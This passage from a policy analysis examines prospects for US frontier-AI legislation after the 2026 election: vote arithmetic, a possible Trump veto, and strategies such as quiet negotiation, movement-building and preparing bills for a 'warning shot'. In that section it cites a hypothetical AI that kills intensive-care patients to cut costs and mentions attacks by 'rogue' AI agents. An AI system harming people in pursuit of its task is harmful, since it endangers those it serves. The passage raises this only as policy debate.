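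The bill would also take time to work. If it became law in March 2027, the frameworks and first audits would be due in March 2028. The Commerce Department would have until September 2027 to write the rules for verifiers, and the largest companies would have a year from the first licence to hire one. If the department used all its time, no company would have to hire a verifier before autumn 2028. Only the emergency power might matter much sooner.

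LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no action on the FRONTIER Act by early September beyond its referral to two House committees. If Congress doesn't pass these bills before the session ends in early January, sponsors will have to introduce them again.

### The votes in the new Congress

Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, counting two independents who vote with them. Lee (2026), in *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years*, puts them at 260 seats in the House with two races still uncalled. Assuming that everyone votes and no Democrat defects, they need this many Republicans:

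| | Senate | House |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic seats | 56 | 260 |
| Republicans needed to pass a bill | 4, to end a filibuster | None |
| Republicans needed to override a veto | 11 of 44 | 30 of about 174 |

The election removed one of the obstacles that stopped AI bills in September. Democratic leaders, rather than a Republican Speaker, will decide which bills reach the House floor. They can also pass a bill even if a few Democrats vote against it, because the House requires only a simple majority.

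Winning over four Republican senators looks achievable. Hawley has his own bill, and Thune, who will lead the Senate's Republicans in the minority, has been negotiating one with Klobuchar. Because Thune has worked on a testing requirement, he will find it harder to unite his party against every version of one. But he was majority leader throughout the alarm, and his plan had not become law by the election.

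Several of the new Democratic senators come from states that usually vote Republican, and some of them could vote against a ban on superintelligence or a very strict liability rule. For each Democrat who voted no, the bill would need one more Republican, so if three voted no, it would need seven Republicans.

In *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?*, Stevenson (2026) quotes the political scientist Sarah Binder, who thinks a bill moderate enough to win four Republicans might attract a dozen or more, because few senators sit near the centre. Twelve Republicans and all 56 Democrats would make 68 votes, one more than a veto override requires. By the same reasoning, a bill only slightly too strong for those Republicans might win almost none of them.

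The 2007 stem-cell votes are a rough guide to how many Republicans might defy a president of their own party. Bush had promised a veto, yet 17 of the 49 Republican senators and 37 of roughly 200 Republican representatives voted for the bill. At the same rates, an AI bill in 2027 would win about 15 Republican senators and 32 representatives, for totals of 71 and 292, which is enough to override a veto, though only just in the House. But congressional Republicans have become more loyal to their presidents since then, and most of the public backed stem-cell research when polls asked about it specifically, whereas support for "more regulation" of AI is much vaguer.

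Neither reconciliation nor abolishing the filibuster would get a bill past a veto, so the realistic choices are to satisfy Trump, win the votes of a quarter of Senate Republicans, or put the text in a bill he needs.

### Would Trump sign?

Trump has often described AI as a race with China and regulation as a handicap, and has told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins". He also has ordinary political reasons to refuse a bill. A new law would look like an achievement of the Democratic Congress, and because he cannot run for president again, losing votes matters less to him than to Republicans who face re-election in 2028.

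Hashim expects the defeat to change Trump's mind, because Trump hates losing and may replace the advisers who steered the party towards the AI industry. He also expects companies to soften their opposition, since they have to deal with a Democratic Congress now and perhaps a Democratic president after 2028. Hashim more or less admits that he is guessing about an unpredictable man, but the September accord makes the guess reasonable. Trump had already moved from calling the danger a hoax to asking companies for commitments before he lost the election.

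Krehbiel's formula for how far a pivot lets the law move illustrates how the strength of the bill Trump would accept depends on present policy. On an invented scale, 0 means there are no federal rules and 10 means every frontier model needs government approval. If Trump's favourite policy is 1.5 and present policy is 0, he should accept anything up to 3. If the June order and the accord have already moved present policy to 1, the limit falls to 2. The accord may therefore be a sign that Trump will accept some oversight, but also a reason for him to reject more.

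The formula has only one dimension, so it leaves out Trump's wish to get rid of state AI laws, which he has tried to do several times. New York's and Illinois's rules take effect in January 2027, which will make companies want a single national law more than before. Trump might accept tougher duties in exchange for preemption, and Democrats would then have to decide how much state power to give up.

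Democrats have other bargaining tools. Their Senate majority can refuse to confirm Trump's nominees, and Franzen includes spending negotiations among the powers Democrats gained in the election. Party leaders could tie an AI bill to either one, although they will want to use the same leverage for health care, prices and other issues that matter more to their voters. They could also try to attach the AI bill to the annual defence bill, which Congress passed over Trump's veto in his first term.

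### Early 2027, or not before 2029?

Hashim makes the most optimistic forecast. Writing in the newsletter Transformer on 4 November, the day after the election, he predicted that a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act would pass "in the first few months of next year". It would set strict safety rules, require the most powerful models to be tested and approved, and displace fewer state laws. He thinks Democrats now need to compromise much less, Republicans will feel freer to oppose Trump, and members of Congress will be less afraid of the industry's campaign money. He even considers strict liability for developers, or a temporary ban on data centres, possible.

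Investors also seemed to take the election seriously. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) reports that technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after it. The fall does not show which rules investors expected. Hashim quotes a Goldman Sachs warning that temporary bans on data centres might affect about 45% of planned capacity, which would hurt these companies even if Congress passed nothing.

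In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Juan Londoño (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same election. He argues that any law is likely to be light-touch because the bill has to survive a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation. Cato would like that result, but the argument doesn't depend on its preferences. A larger Democratic majority reduces the need to compromise with House Republicans but hardly changes the need to compromise with Trump.

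Basu was even more pessimistic. In September he thought consensus was almost unimaginable until early 2029, whichever party won Congress, though he allowed that pressure might produce some narrow bipartisan measures. His forecast already covered a Democratic victory, so the election result alone does not refute it. But Trump has since signed the accord, which weakens Basu's portrayal of him as a president with no interest in restraint.

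Haven is worried about the Democrats because she expects technology companies to spend heavily to win them back, now that an alliance with Trump is worth less. If she is right, a law could still pass, but companies would have more influence over its contents. Casey Burgat, who directs a programme on legislative affairs at George Washington University, told Newsweek that investigations would come first because he saw little room for "bipartisan legislating right now".

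Hashim's argument is strongest on whether Democrats can find four Republicans and weakest on timing. New committees have to organise, hold hearings and agree on a text. Even after years of hearings, the KIDS Act took more than three months to move from a House committee to the floor. Legislators working on AI have a draft to start from, but Democrats have not settled whether they want audits, government testing or a ban. A law by spring would be remarkably fast unless a new disaster sped up the process.

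His forecast also includes approval of the most powerful models and narrower preemption, which would both make the bill better for Democrats and worse for Trump. A bill with both features would probably need a veto override, which would require eleven Republican senators to defy Trump and support a stricter law than any of the three Democratic states has passed.

A law closer to the FRONTIER Act, or to Thune and Klobuchar's narrower plan, is more likely than the one Hashim describes, and more likely late in 2027 than early. It would require companies to test, publish and report, require some outside auditing, and displace at least part of the state laws. The defence bill or a spending package would be a natural place for it. Its passage is far from certain, because Democrats would have to accept preemption and Trump would have to accept binding duties, and neither has done so yet. Smith expects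 state rules to remain a patchwork even if the election brings a federal standard. That is plausible, since a federal law about catastrophic risk would leave states free to regulate chatbots, hiring software and data centres.

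## Should AI rules be sought early, quietly or after a crisis?

Supporters of binding rules for frontier AI disagree about how to get them through a divided Congress, and most of the disagreement is about public attention. Some want to legislate before party positions harden further. Others want to negotiate out of public view, build a bipartisan popular movement, or have a bill ready for a crisis.

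### Acting before the parties divide

Until the parties take sides, legislators can judge a bill mostly by its contents, and donors have little reason to punish a compromise. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* also argues for moving early, on the grounds that good safety practices already exist but nobody enforces them, so waiting for better policy ideas gains little.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a technology is easy to change while it is new, but nobody yet knows enough about its effects to say what should change. Once the harm is plain, so many people and businesses rely on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Scholars call this Collingridge's dilemma. It gets worse when the issue becomes identified with one party, because that makes change politically harder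 and can happen well before there is evidence of harm.

*Preparing for a warning shot* quotes an earlier argument by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that much stronger action should wait for better evidence of imminent danger and enough knowledge of that danger to write rules. By September 2026 Anthropic's leaders were calling for slower development, but by then most members of Congress with a public position on AI had sided with their own party.

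Rules written early can also become outdated. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, gives the examples of a pause at the level of GPT-4 (OpenAI's leading model of 2023) and a threshold of about 10²⁵ training operations. He thought both were already unworkable by September 2025. One reason is that developers now get better results by letting a model compute for longer when it answers, and a limit on training doesn't cover that computation.

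Collingridge advised legislators to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, and they can do this in several ways, such as by scheduling regular reviews. California's SB 53 requires a state department to recommend every year whether to update definitions such as "frontier model". The legislature still has to act on the recommendation, which is fairly easy in a state that one party controls but would be much harder in Congress.

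A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. This removes outdated rules, but it also means that gridlock, which normally keeps a law in place, ends it instead. In 1994 Congress banned many semi-automatic rifles for ten years, and the ban lapsed in 2004 because Congress didn't renew it. Congress did make permanent 14 of the 16 expiring surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001. Gun control divided the parties by 2004, while surveillance had supporters in both. Sponsors who expect AI to become more partisan should therefore be wary of putting a sunset clause on safety duties.

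Supporters of AI rules have more to gain from putting an expiry date on preemption. The draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026 would have barred states from regulating AI development, but only for three years. If the parties were deadlocked when such a ban expired, the states would get their powers back.

The third option is delegation, in which Congress sets the goal and an agency writes and updates the details. The European Commission, for example, can change the computing threshold in the EU's AI Act without new legislation. Britain's 1990 law on embryo research let ministers propose new research purposes by regulation, and Parliament used this process to extend the law to stem cell research. But American agencies answer to the president, and in 2024 courts stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. Congress would have to define the agency's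 powers clearly and accept that some presidents will barely use them.

Early rules probably suffer least from Collingridge's dilemma when they require companies to report incidents and submit to audits, because the reports give regulators knowledge they lack early on. Agreement on reporting doesn't guarantee agreement on stricter rules, as Jacobson and colleagues' warning about a pseudo-consensus implies.

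It is already late to seek early rules for AI in general, but specific questions are more open. In mid-September 2026, neither party had united behind a legislative plan, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

### Keeping attention low

In *Seductive Salience*, Leicht makes the fullest case for seeking AI rules quietly. He argues that once some aspect of AI becomes prominent, policy on it follows the public mood more than the merits. If job losses become the issue, for instance, people will blame AI for unemployment whatever caused it. Politicians will also fit AI into the campaigns they were already running, as Senator Bernie Sanders did with his case against corporate power.

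He accepts that some policies need public pressure, such as large-scale redistribution if AI replaces many workers. He thinks frontier safety is different because a slightly wrong rule could do more harm than good. A heavy-handed law might lead companies to use their best models only internally, where the public has less influence over them. He therefore wants the industry and safety groups to spend their political money on keeping the subject out of campaigns while they negotiate, which would put the "Secret Congress" argument into practice.

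Leicht admits that delaying the public's say troubles him, but he argues that elected representatives may try to find a solution first and that voters can judge the result at the next presidential election. This is a reasonable account of representative government, but voters will struggle to judge a record that both sides have paid to keep out of public view.

Seeking rules quietly may also help the industry more than the public, as Culpepper found with takeover rules. Leicht replies that safety groups have money and access in Washington, unlike the small charities that once fought tobacco companies. He also tells companies that if they refuse to compromise, their opponents will turn to populists, who will write worse rules. That threat works only if somebody can and will carry it out. A company that expected every safety group to stay quiet would have little reason to concede, so the quiet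 strategy depends partly on the noisy campaigners Leicht criticises.

New York's RAISE Act is a fair example of what can happen when AI rules are sought quietly. It passed with many Republican votes while few voters were paying attention, but it lost its strongest provision in negotiations before the governor signed it.

A more basic problem is that people have already noticed AI, and nobody can undo that. ChinaTalk's *How AI becomes a political crisis*, an interview with Leicht, opens by remarking that the level of attention feels different from six months earlier. But few voters will follow a dispute over who licenses an auditor, so negotiators may still be able to settle individual provisions quietly.

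Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar tried something like this. Aides told Roll Call in September that the senators' unpublished bill built on one they had got through committee in the previous Congress. LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, relays a report that an Anthropic researcher's very public resignation was the main motive for the talks. If so, publicity prompted the private negotiations. Even then, Thune was unsure whether the bill would get "any traction".

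Advocates can avoid publicity and still be direct with legislators. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Alfour (2026) complains that policy groups worry too much about looking respectable, when most politicians have never heard that AI might cause human extinction. His organisation, ControlAI, tells politicians about this risk directly. Fewer of them can be unaware of the argument since the warnings of September 2026, so persuading them probably matters more now than informing them.

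### A movement in both parties

Jeffrey Heninger blames American environmentalists' alliances for much of the partisan divide over climate. His *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism*, published by AI Impacts in 2024, recommends above all making allies among politicians and think tanks of both parties. He also urges campaigners to keep trying after one party starts to turn against them, because a division can always get worse. Even in 1995, he notes, only one conservative think tank regularly promoted climate scepticism, so environmentalists might still have won influence at the others.

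His second warning is about flawed bills. The 1993 energy tax and the Kyoto Protocol both failed and gave opponents something to unite against. He wants campaigners to draft carefully and avoid fights they are likely to lose. On this view, a badly written ban on superintelligence could do damage even if it never came to a vote.

Heninger also advises groups against taking positions on unrelated issues. More people agree with a group about the environment than agree with it about the environment, abortion and the Middle East, so it loses supporters with each position it adds. Local campaigns are less likely to divide people by party, because there is often no national party line to follow. The 2026 votes on data centres are consistent with this, since both Republican and Democratic areas approved restrictions.

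*AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause*, a 2026 essay, applies the same advice to individuals. It imagines an astronomer who finds an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting Earth in 2035 and posts about zoning reform between television appearances. Even if she is right about zoning, people will start to wonder how worried she really is. The essay accepts that AI safety is political, since it involves licences and treaties, but asks AI safety advocates to give up what it calls "hobby politics". Organisations would endorse nobody, except perhaps over AI safety, and their public figures would keep their views on other issues to themselves. They would also have to recruit champions on the left and the right, because climate change became partisan despite its universal message.

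Other advocates want almost the opposite. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that years of insider work left a vacuum that lobbyists and populists have filled. It quotes Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First, who wants to start with jobs, children and surveillance because people already feel those problems. Some evidence suggests this would attract more people. *AI risk communication for public mobilization*, from the European think tank CFG, reports a test of messages on 1,063 people. Risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and existential risk came last in every demographic group.

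The two approaches conflict less than they seem to, because some causes the movement could add are much more partisan than others. Child safety has attracted large majorities from both parties in Congress, so the movement would probably lose few Republicans by working with parents' groups. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* suggests working with No Kings, the protest movement against President Trump, but that alliance would drive away nearly all Republicans.

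Leicht worries instead that everyday concerns will displace catastrophic risk, because a legislator can satisfy a general demand to regulate AI with a law on children's chatbots. He also thinks a movement built with donors' money would look fake. In his view, the campaign against the 2025 ban on state AI laws worked because senators believed the opposition was spontaneous. He would rather fund small groups that speak for a real constituency, such as artists worried about copyright.

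Even a disciplined movement may not prevent partisan coding, because campaigners do not control the people who do most to cause it. A president can take a side, and an industry can decide that it is better off with one party protecting it. But public attention doesn't always divide the parties. Republican local officials became much more favourable to regulation after ChatGPT made AI famous, and some Republican politicians moved the same way during the alarm of September 2026. Campaigners can probably make a party divide somewhat less likely, which is a weaker claim than Heninger's view that environmentalists could have avoided theirs.

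### Would a law passed by one party last?

If a partisan divide is coming anyway, advocates might do better to commit to one party. A commenter on *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* argues for joining the left, which already wants to restrain AI, and calls not doing so one of the AI safety community's biggest missed chances. A committed party can prioritize a bill and pass it when it wins, as Democrats did in California. In Washington, though, 56 Senate seats are not enough to break a filibuster, and the next president may belong to the other party.

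Berry, Burden and Howell's *After Enactment* (2010) followed federal domestic programmes created between 1971 and 2003. Programmes were more likely to end or shrink when the partisan make-up of Congress moved away from that of the Congress that had created them. But most of these programmes spent money, which Congress has to appropriate repeatedly, while a rule for companies stays in force until somebody changes it.

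The filibuster protects such a rule, because its opponents also need 60 votes to repeal it. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which tightened financial regulation after the crash of 2008, is an example. Only three Republicans in each chamber voted for the final bill. Republicans later controlled Congress and the presidency twice without repealing it, although in 2018 they loosened its rules for medium-sized banks with help from some Democrats.

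Enforcement of Dodd-Frank proved easier to undo than the statute itself. The law created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, and in February 2025 the Trump administration told the bureau's staff to stop most of their work. That summer Republicans used reconciliation to cut the maximum funding the bureau could draw by nearly half. An AI law passed mainly by Democrats could likewise stay on the books while a Republican president appoints officials with no interest in using it. Support from both parties doesn't guarantee enforcement either, since Trump repeatedly declined to enforce the TikTok law.

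Companies that have already paid for audits and safety teams might help to protect an AI law that also burdens new competitors. A law that relies on emergency orders from an official creates no such supporters, because it requires nothing of companies until the official acts.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Democrats have a 20% chance of eventually passing a strict AI law alone, and that the law would have a 50% chance of surviving the next change of president in working order. A milder law with support from both parties has a 50% chance of passing and a 90% chance of surviving. The strict law then has a 10% chance of both passing and surviving, compared with 45% for the milder one, so it would have to do more than four and a half times as much good to be the better choice. Someone who thinks mild rules are nearly useless against catastrophic risk could still prefer the strict law.

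### Having a bill ready for a disaster

In debates about AI safety, a *warning shot* is a harmful event short of catastrophe that convinces people of a greater danger. Early writers on AI risk often assumed there would be no warning shots, because a system dangerous enough to cause alarm would already be too powerful to stop. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that this assumption is now less likely to hold. Models are very good at some things and poor at others, so a system might attempt something dangerous and fail in public. Legislators could then respond to a real failure, which they find much easier than acting on a forecast.

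Crises sometimes bring the parties together. Solender calls them the most common occasion for cooperation in today's Congress, and cites the laws on infrastructure, semiconductors and guns that passed in 2021 and 2022. Few issues were more partisan than guns, yet 15 Republican senators voted for the gun law, which President Biden signed about a month after a gunman killed 19 children at a school in Uvalde, Texas. The law was modest. It added checks on buyers under 21 but did not ban any weapons.

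*Warning shots for AI existential risk* lists the conditions an event must meet to produce effective action. It must happen early enough and be vivid, sudden and surprising. People must blame AI for it and want less AI development as a result, and a suitable policy must be available. Several obvious candidates fail to meet these conditions. After a pandemic, investigators might never establish whether AI helped to create the pathogen, given that they still dispute the origin of COVID-19. A cyberattack on a power grid would be vivid, but the natural response would be to buy better AI for defence. The article concludes that a warning shot that produces the right response may well never happen.

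Even a clear event needs interpreting. The pseudonymous writer Gwern points out that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation", since people can see the same event as a warning or as an easily fixed bug. In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, imagines an AI system that kills several thousand intensive-care patients because it decides this will reduce costs and suffering. Hospitals first report power cuts and faulty updates, rumours of murder spread, and by the time investigators find the cause, much of the public has lost interest. She argues that people will recognise such an event as a warning only if campaigners have already explained the danger to them.

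The discovery of the ozone hole in 1985 supports her view. Scientists had already predicted that certain chemicals would deplete the ozone layer, according to a list of past warning signs on AI Impacts' wiki, and governments agreed to limit those chemicals in 1987. According to the same list, it is unclear whether extreme weather affects climate policy. Scientists can rarely link a single storm to climate change as confidently as they can link the ozone hole to those chemicals.

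The events of 2026 were a partial test for AI. In July, Representatives Lieu and Moran introduced their "kill switch" bill just after an incident that *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes as unprecedented. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in some emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). In September, after more incidents, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal wanted government testing. Two weeks later, Hawley also wanted to make companies liable for attacks by their AI agents, which Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) says put him at odds with much of his party. Speaker Johnson thought companies could regulate themselves, and Trump denied there was any danger.

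So Congress had several bills ready but had not agreed on which problem the incidents had revealed. A commenter on Elmore's essay recommends keeping binders of proposals for such moments. These would help more if the main sponsors had already agreed on which proposal to pursue.

Legislating quickly after a crisis has its own risks. Congress passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001, and has argued about its surveillance powers ever since. In *Will there be warning shots?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to halt frontier AI development, point out that officials who already wanted to overthrow Iraq's government used the same attacks as a reason, although Iraq was largely unconnected with them. They argue that prepared politicians might similarly use a minor AI disaster to ban superintelligence. The Iraq precedent is worrying, because the policy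 people have ready may have little to do with the event.

A disaster can also create a party divide. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of COVID-19, which in theory was an ideal occasion to restrict experiments that make viruses more dangerous. In August 2025 they found such research largely unrestricted worldwide, and thought politicisation had perhaps made the problem harder to solve.

### What each strategy assumes

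| Strategy | What attention does to the parties | How much depends on a one-party law lasting |
|---|---|---|
| Legislate early | Divides them, probably soon | Little, if both parties vote for the law |
| Stay quiet | Divides them, but advocates can delay it | Little, for the same reason |
| Build a movement in both parties | Divides them only if campaigners or opponents tie the issue to one side | Little, and Heninger expects one-party policy to keep changing |
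| Commit to one party | Divides them whatever campaigners do | Almost everything |
| Prepare for a disaster | Can unite them briefly, if they agree on the cause | Some, since one party may act alone |

Some of these strategies work well together. A bill that negotiators draft quietly this year could be the one Congress takes up after an accident. But a mass movement and a quiet negotiation interfere with each other, because the negotiators need AI to stay obscure while the campaigners are trying to make it prominent.

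The choice also depends on how soon the danger comes. If most industry leaders are right to expect hugely powerful systems within two years, a law would cover the most important period even if the next president ignored it from 2029, so it would matter less whether the law lasted. That might strengthen the case for acting through one party, but during those two years Democrats could pass laws alone only in the states, because Trump could veto a federal one.
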